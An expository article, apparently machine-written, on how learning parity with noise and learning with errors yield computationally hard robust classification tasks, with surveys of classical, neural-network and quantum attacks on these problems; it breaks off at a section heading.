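# Learning Parity with Noise and Learning with Errors as Sources of Computationally Hard Robust Classification

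## What does it mean for robust classification to be computationally hard?

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Machine learning produces classifiers from labelled examples, and for many tasks they do well on new inputs of the same kind. They often do badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has deliberately altered slightly. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) reported in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best ordinary classifiers labelled more than 95% of the pictures correctly, while the best defended one fell below 50% against an attacker who could shift each pixel value by about a hundredth. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, still described robustness for large modern systems as "far from reach".

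One possible explanation is that a classifier that withstands the alterations exists, but no algorithm can find it, or even run it, in a realistic amount of time. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, constructed tasks of this kind. The hardness of some of these tasks rests on learning parity with noise (LPN) and learning with errors (LWE), two conjectures from cryptography that no reasonably fast algorithm can tell noisy codewords from random vectors. Understanding what these constructions prove requires exact definitions of "robust" and "hard".

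### Robust classifiers

A classification task has two distributions over inputs, $D_0$ and $D_1$, one for each label. The inputs are usually strings of $n$ bits. A classifier $R$ takes an input and outputs 0 or 1. It has good clean accuracy if, for both values of $b$, it outputs $b$ on at least 99% of inputs drawn from $D_b$. A learner does not know the distributions and must output a classifier after receiving a moderate number of samples from each. A learner for a single fixed pair of distributions could have a suitable classifier built in, so the theory deals with families of tasks, where the pair is chosen at random and the learner must handle whichever pair is chosen.

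Now let somebody move the input before the classifier sees it. Write $B(x,\varepsilon)$ for the ball of all points within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For bit strings the distance is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. A classifier $R$ is a robust classifier of radius $\varepsilon$ if, for $b=0$ and $b=1$,

$$\Pr_{x\leftarrow D_b}\big[R(x')=b \text{ for all } x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)\big]\ \ge\ 0.99 .$$

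Because "for all" is inside the probability, a single error anywhere in the ball around an input counts as a failure on that input. For 100-bit strings and $\varepsilon=2$, the ball contains $1+100+4950=5051$ points, and a classifier that gets 5050 of them right still fails.

A toy example shows how much clean and robust accuracy can differ. Let $D_0$ always produce nine zeros and $D_1$ nine ones. The classifier that reads only the first bit has perfect clean accuracy, but flipping that bit changes its answer. The classifier that takes the majority of the nine bits is robust with radius 4. No classifier is robust with radius 5, because a string with five ones lies within five flips of both inputs and can receive only one label. In general, however much computing power is available, a classifier can be robust with radius $\varepsilon$ only if typical inputs of the two classes lie more than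 $2\varepsilon$ apart.

### Efficiency and indistinguishability

An efficient algorithm's running time grows at most polynomially in the input size $n$, while an unbounded algorithm's running time has no limit. Degwekar and colleagues warn that this definition of efficiency is coarse, and it does include algorithms that take $n^{50}$ steps.

When an algorithm guesses a fair coin flip, its advantage is the amount by which its chance of being right exceeds one half. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, it falls below $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, although it is still larger than $n^{-10}$ at $n=50$ and only stays smaller from $n=59$ onward. The standard is this strict because repetition can amplify small advantages. An algorithm with an advantage of $1/n^3$ can repeat the test on roughly $n^6$ samples from the same source, take the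 majority verdict, and be right nearly always, in polynomial time. No polynomial number of repetitions makes a negligible advantage useful.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts samples from both with the same probability, up to a negligible difference. For example, $n$-bit strings whose last bit is the parity of the others are easy to distinguish from uniformly random strings, because a test that recomputes the parity accepts all of the former and half of the latter. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that stretches $n/2$ random bits into $n$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from uniformly random ones. The existence of such generators is an assumption that cryptographers have relied on for decades. With $n=256$, a generator has at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs among $2^{256}$ strings, so its output distribution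 barely overlaps with the uniform distribution. An unbounded algorithm could tell the two apart by listing the outputs, and would mistake a random string for one of them with probability at most $2^{-128}$, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

### Five possible situations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four mutually exclusive explanations for the failure of known classifiers. Half a year later, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* that the list omitted a case: we might be given a robust classifier but be unable to run it in reasonable time. Degwekar and colleagues presented the resulting five cases as "worlds".

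1. No robust classifier exists at any cost. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in Bubeck and colleagues' summary, obtained this for data that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions. The noise vector has length about $\sqrt d$, and a shift of constant size in it is enough to defeat any classifier. Against this as an account of photographs stands the fact that humans label them robustly with few errors.
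2. Robust classifiers exist, but none of them is efficient.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes many more samples than clean learning. The standard example comes from Schmidt and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018): two Gaussian clouds that a learner can separate after one sample, while a robust separator needs a number of samples of order $\sqrt d$.
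4. An efficient robust classifier exists, and a modest number of samples contains enough information to pin it down, but no efficient algorithm can extract it from them.
5. Everything is feasible, and at worst nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Lange and colleagues proved a result of this sort for Gaussian data. Their algorithm learns a classifier that is itself robust and nearly as accurate as the best one with a comparably well-behaved boundary, in time polynomial in the dimension once one fixes the desired accuracy and the limit on how much data may lie near the boundary.

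LPN and LWE yield some tasks in which no robust classifier is efficient, and others in which an efficient robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn. In both cases the obstacle is computation, not missing data or classes that are too close together.

### Two definitions of hardness

Degwekar and colleagues define both kinds of hardness through a game. A sampler supplies a task $(D_0,D_1)$. A fair coin fixes the label $b$, and an input $x$ comes from $D_b$. A perturbation adversary $P$, which is an efficient procedure, replaces $x$ with a point $\tilde x$ at distance at most $\varepsilon$. The classifier $R$ sees $\tilde x$ and guesses $b$. The classifier has failed completely if

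$$\Pr\big[R(\tilde x)=b\big]\ \le\ \tfrac12+\mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $\mathrm{negl}$ stands for some negligible function.

*No efficient robust classifier exists* if there is a single $P$ for which this inequality holds for every efficient $R$. The designer of $R$ may know the task completely and study it for an unlimited time beforehand, since only the finished program must have polynomial size.

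*An efficient robust classifier is hard to learn* if there is a single $P$ for which the inequality holds for every $R$ that an efficient learner outputs after drawing samples from $D_0$ and $D_1$. The probability is then taken over the whole experiment, including the random choice of the task.

A task can be hard to learn even though a good classifier for it exists. The usual reason is a trapdoor, which is secret information about the task, such as the prime factors of a large number, that makes the two classes easy to tell apart. Whoever generates the task can write the trapdoor into a classifier, but a learner who has only the samples cannot recover it.

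These definitions require much more than the absence of a robust classifier. The obvious alternative is to negate the earlier formula, so that for every efficient $R$, more than 1% of the inputs have some misclassified point nearby. Degwekar and colleagues considered a version of this and rejected it because a misclassified point does little harm if nobody can find it.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a task in which bad points exist but efficient attackers cannot find them. They start from any classifier with adversarial examples and attach to each input $x$ a short digital signature and the key for checking it. The new classifier verifies the signature first and refuses to answer if it is invalid, so an attacker who changes $x$ must forge a signature for the changed version. Because the signature is short,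 an unbounded attacker can find a valid one by exhaustive search and still stay within the allowed distance. For an efficient attacker, forgery is as hard as breaking the signature scheme. The attacker could also try to replace the key with one of its own, so Garg and colleagues store the key in an error-correcting code that small changes cannot turn into a different key. In another version, the classifier must always answer, and efficient attackers almost never succeed, while unbounded ones push the error to about one half. The negated definition would count that classifier as a failure, even though it would be safe in practice.

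The adversary in the definitions is also universal. The definitions fix the adversary $P$ before the classifier $R$, so one procedure defeats every efficient classifier without querying it. Attacks on real neural networks are seldom universal, since the attacker usually tunes the perturbation to the particular network. Universality makes an example of a hard task stronger, but it limits arguments in the other direction, from hard tasks to cryptography, because the conclusion then covers only tasks with a universal adversary. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether that conclusion extends to adversaries that adapt to the classifier.

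Suppose a task is hard in either sense and also has a robust classifier of radius $\varepsilon$, perhaps one that is slow or contains a trapdoor. That classifier labels at least 99% of the adversary's outputs correctly, because they stay within the ball. The perturbed versions of $D_0$ and $D_1$ are therefore far apart as distributions, but the algorithms under consideration can do no better on them than random guessing. The pseudorandom generator produced the same combination, which is why people looking for hard robust tasks turn to cryptography.

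### The first hard task, and the label bit

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn began by asking whether a shortage of data could be to blame. Suppose that every task in a family has a classifier that is robust except on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, and let $\mathcal F$ be a set that contains one such classifier for each task. They proved that a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log|\mathcal F|$$

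is enough to find a classifier that is robust except on a fraction $\delta+\delta'$. The method is to measure the robust error of every candidate in $\mathcal F$ on the samples and keep the best one. With $\delta=\delta'=0.01$ the factor in front is 200. A family of $2^d$ tasks therefore needs a number of samples proportional to $d$, which is modest. The running time is another matter, since the method goes through $2^d$ candidates and has to search a ball around every sample for each of them.

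The bound is useful only when $\log|\mathcal F|$ is small. Bubeck and colleagues showed that this quantity stays reasonable when neural networks of limited size generate the data, up to small changes, but for arbitrary data it can be extremely large. Lange and colleagues give the example of an exponentially large set of well-separated points with arbitrary labels, where every labelling has a robust classifier but learning it takes exponentially many samples. Learning a non-robust classifier is just as infeasible there, however, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that in the distribution-free worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more samples than standard learning. A lack of data therefore looks like a poor general explanation for why classifiers are not robust.

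Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which robust classification is computationally hard. Each input is a point in $d$-dimensional space that looks like Gaussian noise in every direction except those of a hidden subspace of lower dimension $k$. Along each of the $k$ hidden directions, the coordinate follows one of two distributions, depending on the class. Both distributions match the Gaussian in their first $m$ moments (mean, variance and so on), but they concentrate on sets of numbers about $1/\sqrt m$ apart. Over $k$ directions, these gaps add up to a distance of order $\sqrt{k/m}$ between the classes. Someone who knows the subspace can therefore classify robustly, but to anyone else both classes look like Gaussian noise.

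They proved hardness for statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a function of the input and the label and receives the function's average, up to a small error, instead of seeing individual samples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent all fit this description. Every statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries here, even with extremely precise answers.

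The result had two weaknesses. First, the radius of the robust classifier grew at most like $\log^{1/2} d$ with the dimension $d$, while the inputs have length about $\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, a million dimensions give a radius below 4 for inputs of length 1000. Second, the statistical-query model excludes some real algorithms. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, efficiently solves some problems that need exponentially many statistical queries. This exception matters for hard tasks built from linear codes, because linear codes are defined by linear equations.

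The task described so far is hard even without an adversary, so its hardness is not specific to robustness. Bubeck and colleagues fixed this by adding one coordinate to every input, set to 0 for the first class and to a small number $\rho$ for the second. Later authors borrowed this technique. Classifying unperturbed inputs is now trivial, because the extra coordinate gives the label. An adversary with $\varepsilon>\rho$ can erase that coordinate, leaving the original hard task. For bit strings, the extra coordinate is a single label bit, which the adversary can erase with at most one flip.

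Including a label bit in the input satisfies the definitions, but one could object that the adversary only removes a bit that gives away the answer. Degwekar and colleagues make much the same point about one of their own tasks, which uses a label bit and a pseudorandom function (PRF). They say its difficulty comes from "the hardness of learning the PRF and not from the perturbations". Their LPN and LWE tasks have no label bit. In those tasks the perturbation itself makes the input unreadable, which is much of why they are interesting.

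### The Blum-Blum-Shub task and its gap

In November 2018, Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn replaced the statistical-query model with a cryptographic assumption, which covers all efficient algorithms. In their warm-up example, one class consists of uniformly random $n$-bit strings and the other of outputs from an ordinary pseudorandom generator. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient classifier can beat guessing by more than a negligible amount.

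A robust classifier still exists with unlimited computation, because the generator's outputs are so rare. It answers "generator" whenever the input lies within $\varepsilon$ flips of some output. Up to $\varepsilon$ flips can then make it misclassify a random string only if the string lies within $2\varepsilon$ flips of an output. For $n=1000$ and $\varepsilon=50$, there are at most $2^{500}$ outputs, each with fewer than $2^{469}$ strings within 100 flips, so this can happen to at most one random string in two billion. Bubeck and colleagues call such a classifier maximally robust, meaning that its radius is of the same order as the diameter of the data. They use Euclidean distance, which for two bit strings is the square root of the number of differing bits. Both the radius and the diameter are then of order $\sqrt n$, and a radius of that order allows a constant fraction of the bits to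 be flipped.

To obtain a robust classifier that is efficient but hard to learn, they needed a generator with a trapdoor, and chose the one Blum, Blum and Shub published in 1986. It works modulo $N=pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A random seed determines a starting number that is a square modulo $N$. The generator then repeatedly takes square roots, each time choosing the root that is itself a square, and outputs the parity of every root. The classifier's input is the seed followed by these parities. Taking the roots requires the factors of $N$, although anyone can square a number modulo $N$. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption (roughly, that no efficient algorithm can recognise squares modulo $N$ without the factors), this input looks random.

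For example, let $p=7$, $q=11$ and $N=77$, and let the seed be 2, which we square to get the starting number 4. Modulo 77, the square root of 4 that is itself a square is 9, since $81=77+4$. In the same way, the root of 9 is 25, and the root of 25 is 16. The parities of 9, 25 and 16 are 1, 1 and 0, so the string is the seed 2 followed by 110. Someone who knows the factors can recognise the string by recomputing the three roots from the seed and checking that their parities match. A random string of realistic length would almost certainly fail this check.

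With a label bit added, this construction is meant to be trivial to classify on clean inputs, to be impossible to learn robustly, and to have an efficient, maximally robust classifier. The last property does not follow, because the paper's two supporting statements, though true, concern different classifiers. The counting argument gives a maximally robust classifier that has to search through all the outputs. The classifier from the factorisation is efficient, but the proof covers only unperturbed inputs.

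Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the test can fail when one bit of the seed flips. If the seed in the toy example changes from 2 (binary 10) to 3 (binary 11), the starting number becomes 9, the roots are 25, 16 and 4, and their parities are 100. These no longer match 110, so the test labels the string random. Changing the seed makes all the numbers computed from it unrelated to the original ones. Flips among the later bits are less serious, since a test can tolerate some mismatches.

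Someone who knows the factors can try to undo the flips by testing every string within $c$ flips of the input. This takes polynomial time for constant $c$, so there is an efficient robust classifier for any constant number of flips. The search becomes impractical as $c$ grows. A string of 2000 bits has about 1.3 billion neighbours at distance exactly 3, which a computer can handle, but more than $10^{47}$ at distance 20. Degwekar and colleagues could not find a method that works when the number of flips grows with $n$, however slowly.

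Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Degwekar and colleagues connect the question to an older one in computational number theory, which asks whether the factors still help without the one number that the string contains in full. Work on a close relative of the generator suggests that this will be hard to answer. In *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator*, Davis, Green and colleagues (2023) tried to determine whether knowing the factors breaks that generator, but could not. They did show that being able to invert its basic step is not enough by itself. The output would stay pseudorandom even if that step were a random permutation that everybody could invert, so an attack has to exploit the algebra of modular powers.

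*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the work, merges the two earlier papers. It still lists an efficient, maximally robust classifier among the task's properties, but a remark then acknowledges the problem with the seed and credits Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan with a fix. The fix encodes every string, random or generated, with an error-correcting code that tolerates a constant fraction of flipped bits. Someone who knows the factors can decode the string, which restores the seed exactly, and then run the test. The code doesn't help an efficient learner, because anyone can encode and decode easily and the learner must still distinguish generated strings from random ones. The repaired task needs the generator for hardness, the code for robustness and a label bit for clean accuracy.

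## What are LPN and LWE, and how well have they stood up to attack?

Learning parity with noise (LPN) and learning with errors (LWE) are based on random codes, for which nobody knows an efficient way to remove the noise. In contrast, anybody can decode the error-correcting code that repairs the Blum-Blum-Shub task.

### Linear codes and LPN

A linear code consists of all the vectors that one can form by adding up rows of a generator matrix $A$. For LPN the arithmetic is modulo 2, so $1+1=0$. If $A$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, a secret $s$ of $n$ bits selects the rows to add, and the result is the codeword $sA$, a string of $m$ bits. Here is a small example with $n=3$ and $m=6$:

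$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The secret $(s_1,s_2,s_3)$ becomes the codeword $(s_1,\,s_2,\,s_3,\,s_1+s_2,\,s_1+s_3,\,s_2+s_3)$, so 101 becomes 101101. Any two of the eight codewords differ in at least three bits, so if a single bit flips, the original codeword is still the nearest one in Hamming distance.

A parity check is a vector whose inner product with every codeword is zero. In the example, 110100 is a parity check because $s_1+s_2+(s_1+s_2)=0$, and so are 101010 and 011001. These three vectors are the rows of a parity-check matrix $H$, and a string is a codeword exactly when it passes all three checks. Since codewords always pass, the outcome on a noisy codeword depends only on the noise. For example, flipping the second bit of 101101 gives 111101, which fails the two checks that involve position 2 and passes the other.

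Anyone can compute a parity-check matrix for a random code by linear algebra, but these checks have ones in about half of their positions. Each check therefore adds up many noise bits, so its outcome is close to a fair coin flip. Sparse parity checks avoid this problem, so they can serve as a trapdoor.

In LPN, the matrix $A$ and the secret $s$ are uniformly random, and each bit of the noise vector $e$ is 1 with probability $\eta$, the noise rate. The search problem is to find $s$ from $A$ and $sA+e$. The decision problem is to distinguish $(A,\,sA+e)$ from $(A,r)$, where $r$ is a uniformly random string. If $A$ is the matrix above, $sA+e$ is 111101, and about one bit in six has flipped, the answer to the search problem is 101. The decision problem makes little sense at this size, because 56 of the 64 possible strings lie within one flip of a codeword. It does make sense when $n=1000$, $m=4000$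 and $\eta=0.1$, because fewer than one string in $2^{1100}$ then lies within 400 flips of a codeword.

A classifier only has to make a decision, so the hard classification tasks need the decision version to be hard. It is no easier than the search version, as Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*. Given an algorithm for the decision problem, one can find the first bit of $s$ by flipping the top entry of each column of $A$ with probability one half and leaving the noisy string alone. If $s_1=0$, the top entries have no effect, so the result is still a valid LPN instance. If $s_1=1$, every flip changes the correct codeword bit, so the string is no longer related to the matrix and looks random. The algorithm's answer therefore reveals $s_1$, and the other bits can be found in the same way. If the algorithm's advantage is small, the test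 has to be repeated on fresh coordinates, so this simple argument needs extra coordinates.

Without noise, both versions are easy. Each coordinate gives one linear equation in the bits of $s$, and Gaussian elimination solves $n$ independent equations in about $n^3$ steps, which for $n=1000$ is about a second's work. Noise ruins the method because elimination works by adding equations together. The sum of $k$ noisy equations is wrong with probability

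$$\frac{1-(1-2\eta)^k}{2}.$$

At $\eta=0.1$, a sum of 20 equations is already wrong 49.4% of the time, and elimination with a thousand unknowns adds up hundreds.

### LWE and lattices

LWE replaces bits with integers modulo a larger number $q$, and flips with small errors. The entries of $A$ and $s$ are uniformly random modulo $q$, and every coordinate of $sA$ receives an error, typically a rounded Gaussian much narrower than $q$. The search and decision problems are the same as before. Take $q=17$, the secret $s=(3,5)$ and

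$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&5&4&10\\7&1&6&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The codeword is $(7,3,8,11)$. Adding the errors $(1,-1,0,1)$ gives $(8,2,8,12)$.

Elimination on the first two coordinates of the clean codeword returns $(3,5)$. On the noisy codeword it returns $(11,15)$, which is wrong in both entries even though the noise changed each coordinate by at most 1. The mistake can be detected, because $(11,15)$ misses the two remaining coordinates by 7 each. With two unknowns one could try all 289 possible secrets, but with hundreds of unknowns there are too many.

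Most attacks on LWE treat it as a problem about a lattice, which is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The lattice here contains every integer vector whose entries differ from a codeword's by multiples of 17, such as $(7,3,8,11)$ and $(7,3,-9,28)$. A noisy codeword is a point close to the lattice, and solving the search problem means finding the nearest lattice point.

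Parity checks also work against LWE, but here their entries need to be small. For the matrix above, $(1,-2,2,0)$ is a parity check because its inner product with each row is a multiple of 17. Its inner product with the noisy vector is 20, or 3 modulo 17, which matches its inner product with the errors alone. Errors of size at most 1 can only produce values from −5 to 5, while a random vector produces all 17 values equally often. At realistic sizes, a short enough parity check distinguishes noisy vectors from random ones almost perfectly, so the attacker's problem is to find one.

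### Attacks on LPN

Eugene Prange proposed the oldest serious attack in 1962, three decades before LPN, as a method for decoding in general. Its descendants are called information-set decoding. The attacker picks $n$ of the $m$ coordinates at random, assumes that none of them has flipped, and solves for $s$. The attacker then encodes this candidate and compares the result with the whole string. The encoding of the right secret disagrees with the string in a fraction $\eta$ of the positions, compared with about half for a wrong one. If the candidate is wrong, the attacker picks again.

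For the string 111101 in the small example, positions 1, 2 and 3 give the candidate 111, whose codeword 111000 disagrees with the string in two places. Positions 1, 3 and 4 give 101, whose codeword disagrees in only one. Of the sixteen sets of three positions that determine a secret, eight avoid the flipped bit, so the method needs two attempts on average.

In general all $n$ chosen bits are clean with probability $(1-\eta)^n$. For small $\eta$ the expected number of attempts is therefore about

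$$e^{\eta n}\approx 2^{1.44\,\eta n}.$$

With $n=1000$ and $\eta=0.1$, this takes about $6\cdot10^{45}$ attempts. At $\eta=1/\sqrt n\approx0.032$ it takes about 90 trillion, which a large computer could carry out, and at $\eta=\ln n/n\approx0.007$ it takes about a thousand. If $\eta=c\ln n/n$ for a constant $c$, the number of attempts is about $n^c$, which is polynomial in $n$, so LPN cannot be hard at noise rates of order $\log n/n$ or below.

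Researchers have since refined Prange's method many times, and the refinements matter for choosing key lengths. But the best algorithms that Aggarwal and colleagues list still take time $2^{O(\eta n)}$ when the number of coordinates is moderate. An attacker who can first study $A$ without limit does better. For that case, Aggarwal and colleagues cite a polynomial-time decoder that handles noise rates up to order $\log^2 n/n$.

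Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found an attack whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$ even at constant noise rates. Their algorithm avoids the problem that defeats elimination, which is adding up too many equations, but it needs an enormous supply of equations to choose from. It divides each $n$-bit column of $A$ into $k$ blocks of $n/k$ bits and groups the columns by their last block. Within each group, it subtracts one column from all the others and does the same to the matching bits of the noisy string, so the last block of each resulting column is zero. It then repeats this with the block before it, until only one block is left. The remaining equations involve only $n/k$ bits of the secret, and each is a sum of just $2^{k-1}$ original equations.

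For $n=1000$ and $\eta=0.1$, one could use eight blocks of 125 bits. After seven rounds, each remaining equation is a sum of 128 originals and holds with probability only about $\tfrac12+2\cdot10^{-13}$. About $10^{27}$ such equations are still enough to identify the correct 125 bits, and a fast Fourier-type transform scores all the candidates together. Each round uses up as many as $2^{125}$ columns by subtracting them from others, so the attack needs about $3\cdot10^{38}$ columns. That is fewer than Prange's $6\cdot 10^{45}$ attempts, but Prange's method needs only a few thousand columns. For general $n$, taking $k=\tfrac12\log_2 n$ limits each sum to about $\sqrt n$ equations, and both the time and the number of columns are $2^{O(n/\log n)}$.

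A classifier's input has only polynomially many coordinates, which is too few for the algorithm. In 2005, Vadim Lyubashevsky gave a version that starts from $n^{1+\delta}$ columns, for any constant $\delta>0$, and makes new ones by adding together random groups of them. If each group contains on the order of $n/\log n$ columns, there are more than $2^n$ possible groups, and the sums are close to uniformly random. The sums are also very noisy before the block-cancelling begins, so the algorithm can use only about $\log\log n$ blocks instead of $\log n$, and the running time rises to $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. This is only slightly subexponential, since $\log_2\log_2 n$ is 3.3 at $n=1000$ and 4.3 at $n=10^6$.

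No attack in this family runs in polynomial time once $\eta$ is well above $\log n/n$. The evidence for hardness is decades of failed attempts to find a faster attack, not a theorem. The known attacks still determine how large $n$ must be. At $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, $n$ must be about 8000 just for Prange's method to need $2^{128}$ attempts.

### Attacks on LWE

Prange's idea works poorly on LWE, where most coordinates carry an error and a set of $n$ clean ones is too rare to find. The main tool against LWE is lattice reduction, which turns a basis of long vectors into a basis of shorter ones for the same lattice. In two dimensions it works much like Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. For example, if the basis is $(10,7)$ and $(7,5)$, subtracting the second vector from the first gives $(3,2)$. Subtracting that twice from $(7,5)$ gives $(1,1)$, and two more steps give $(1,0)$ and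 $(0,1)$.

In high dimension it is no longer clear which combinations to subtract. The LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász (1982) always finishes in polynomial time and returns vectors that *An LLL Algorithm for Module Lattices* (Lee, Pellet-Mary and colleagues, 2019) calls "rather short", though they can be longer than the shortest vector by a factor exponential in the dimension. A stronger method, BKZ, finds the shortest vectors inside blocks of $\beta$ dimensions and combines the results. Larger blocks give shorter vectors, but each block takes time exponential in $\beta$.

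How large $\beta$ must be depends on how much room there is between the errors and the modulus. Bai, Jangir and colleagues, in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, give the cost of the classical attacks, for errors of size $|e|$, as

$$2^{O\left(n\,\frac{\log q\,\cdot\,\log n}{(\log q-\log |e|)^2}\right)}.$$

LWE becomes easier when the modulus $q$ grows and the errors stay the same size. With errors of size $\sqrt n$, the exponent is proportional to $n$ if $q=n^2$, because the logarithms cancel, but it drops to order $\sqrt n\log n$ if $q$ is as large as $2^{\sqrt n}$.

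One might conclude that only the ratio of errors to modulus matters. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge showed in 2011 that the errors must also be large in absolute terms. Suppose every error is −1, 0 or 1. Each of these numbers equals its own cube, so every coordinate $b$ with its column $a$ satisfies

$$(b-\langle a,s\rangle)^3-(b-\langle a,s\rangle)=0 \pmod q,$$

where $\langle a,s\rangle$ is the inner product. This equation contains no noise at all. It is cubic in the unknowns, but one can treat every product of up to three unknowns as a new unknown and solve the resulting linear system by elimination. For $n=100$ there are 176,850 such products, so with somewhat more coordinates than that the attack succeeds whatever $q$ is.

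Errors with $D$ possible values give equations of degree $D$ and about $n^D/D!$ new unknowns, which is polynomial in $n$ for constant $D$. For Gaussian errors of width $\sigma$, the running time is roughly $2^{\sigma^2}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. It reaches $2^n$ around $\sigma=\sqrt n$, which is about the width needed by the proofs that base LWE on worst-case lattice problems. The method does not work against LPN because a noise bit can take both possible values, and the resulting equation $e^2=e$ holds for every bit, so it gives no information. A designer can also leave the attack with too few equations by releasing fewer coordinates than the attack has unknowns.

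Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, has now brought the running time of provable attacks on plain decision LWE down to about what Lyubashevsky achieved for LPN, with fewer coordinates. The algorithm takes time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ and needs only slightly more than $n$ coordinates. It works for a polynomial modulus when the errors grow more slowly than any power of $n$, and for errors of polynomial size when the modulus is somewhat larger than polynomial. It does not cover the usual combination of a polynomial modulus and errors of width $\sqrt n$. Even where it applies, it refutes only the belief that LWE takes fully exponential time, and the hard classification tasks do not require LWE to be that hard.

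### Neural networks trained on LWE samples

In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) distinguishes machine-learning cryptanalysis from AI cryptanalysis. In machine-learning cryptanalysis, a researcher trains a network directly on samples from a cryptosystem, then uses it to try to recover a key. In AI cryptanalysis, a language model looks for an attack by analyzing the algorithm, as a human analyst would.

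The best-known work of the first kind on LWE is SALSA, which Emily Wenger, Mingjie Chen, François Charton and Kristin Lauter published in 2022. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the noisy value $b$ from the column $a$. An attacker can recover the secret from a network that has learned even part of this relation. If changing the $i$-th entry of $a$ by a large amount barely changes the prediction, then $s_i$ is probably zero.

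The first version worked only in small dimensions and on secrets with a handful of ones. Its successor, PICANTE, first used lattice reduction to shrink the entries of $A$, and recovered 350-bit secrets with up to 60 ones. This reduction takes a great deal of computing time, so the TAPAS datasets of 2025 provide already reduced samples for others to train on.

These attacks depend on the special secrets. A sum of 60 small numbers seldom wraps around the modulus many times, so the network only has to learn something close to an ordinary linear function. With a uniformly random secret, the sum wraps around constantly and there is no smooth trend to learn. LPN works modulo 2, so the sum wraps around with every second 1 added, and parities are the standard example of a problem on which statistical-query methods such as gradient descent fail.

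Attacks on small secrets can still matter for plain LWE. Given a plain LWE instance, anyone can use $n$ of its coordinates to rewrite the others as an instance whose secret is the error vector of those $n$, so a fast attack on all secrets that look like error vectors would also break plain LWE. SALSA and PICANTE attack sparse binary secrets, and an error vector of the usual width is neither sparse nor binary. They therefore do not break the hard classification tasks, which use uniformly random secrets.

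### Simon's quantum algorithm

In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm led to Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring, released a draft that would have been far more serious, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026). In this problem, the solver is given quantum states, each a superposition of a random number $x$ with the label 0 and the shifted number $x+s$ modulo $N$ with the label 1. The task is to find the shift $s$. Measuring a state yields one of the two numbers and destroys the other, so no single measurement reveals their difference.

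Oded Regev had shown more than twenty years earlier that an efficient solution to the coset problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for LWE, but the connection had not helped attackers. The reduction produces a modulus $N$ of about $2^{n^2}$, and Bai and colleagues note that even with the best known quantum algorithm for the coset problem, this approach does not beat the classical attacks. They also give a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm (the exponent in its running time is a power of $\log n$) for a related problem with a power-of-two modulus. That algorithm needs quasi-polynomially many states, and nobody knows how to obtain suitable ones from LWE.

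Regev's approach to the coset problem requires erasing certain leftover bits, which amounts to solving hard subset-sum problems. Simon proposed a way to erase them without solving those problems. Readers soon found gaps in two of the draft's lemmas. On 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) went further in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, proving that no repair to the analysis can make the algorithm work.

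Each quantum state comes with a classical number, its Fourier label. The algorithm effectively uses only the most significant third of each label, and one can simulate it almost perfectly without the rest. But an algorithm that follows Regev's template and keeps only that third has an advantage of at most order $2^{-n/3}$ times a polynomial in learning even the last bit of the secret. Gupte and colleagues published the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Bernstein (2026) summarised the consequence as a lower bound of $2^{n/9}$ on the amount of computation divided by the success probability.

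*Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm* (Guo and Yang, 2026) gives precise versions and full proofs of three of the draft's lemmas, but the algorithm still fails because it discards information it needs. Simon added a note about the objection on 7 October and posted a revision the next day. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result as of 11 October. Saarinen calls it "genuinely open" whether some other efficient quantum algorithm solves the coset problem.

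A correct algorithm would have broken plain LWE, and Ivezic points out that this would have most directly affected the conservative cryptosystems, which avoid extra algebraic structure. The algorithm would still have needed a quantum computer, so LWE tasks could have remained hard for every classifier that runs on ordinary hardware. LPN would have been unaffected, because Regev's connection concerns lattices and not binary codes.

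### Attacks that exploit structure

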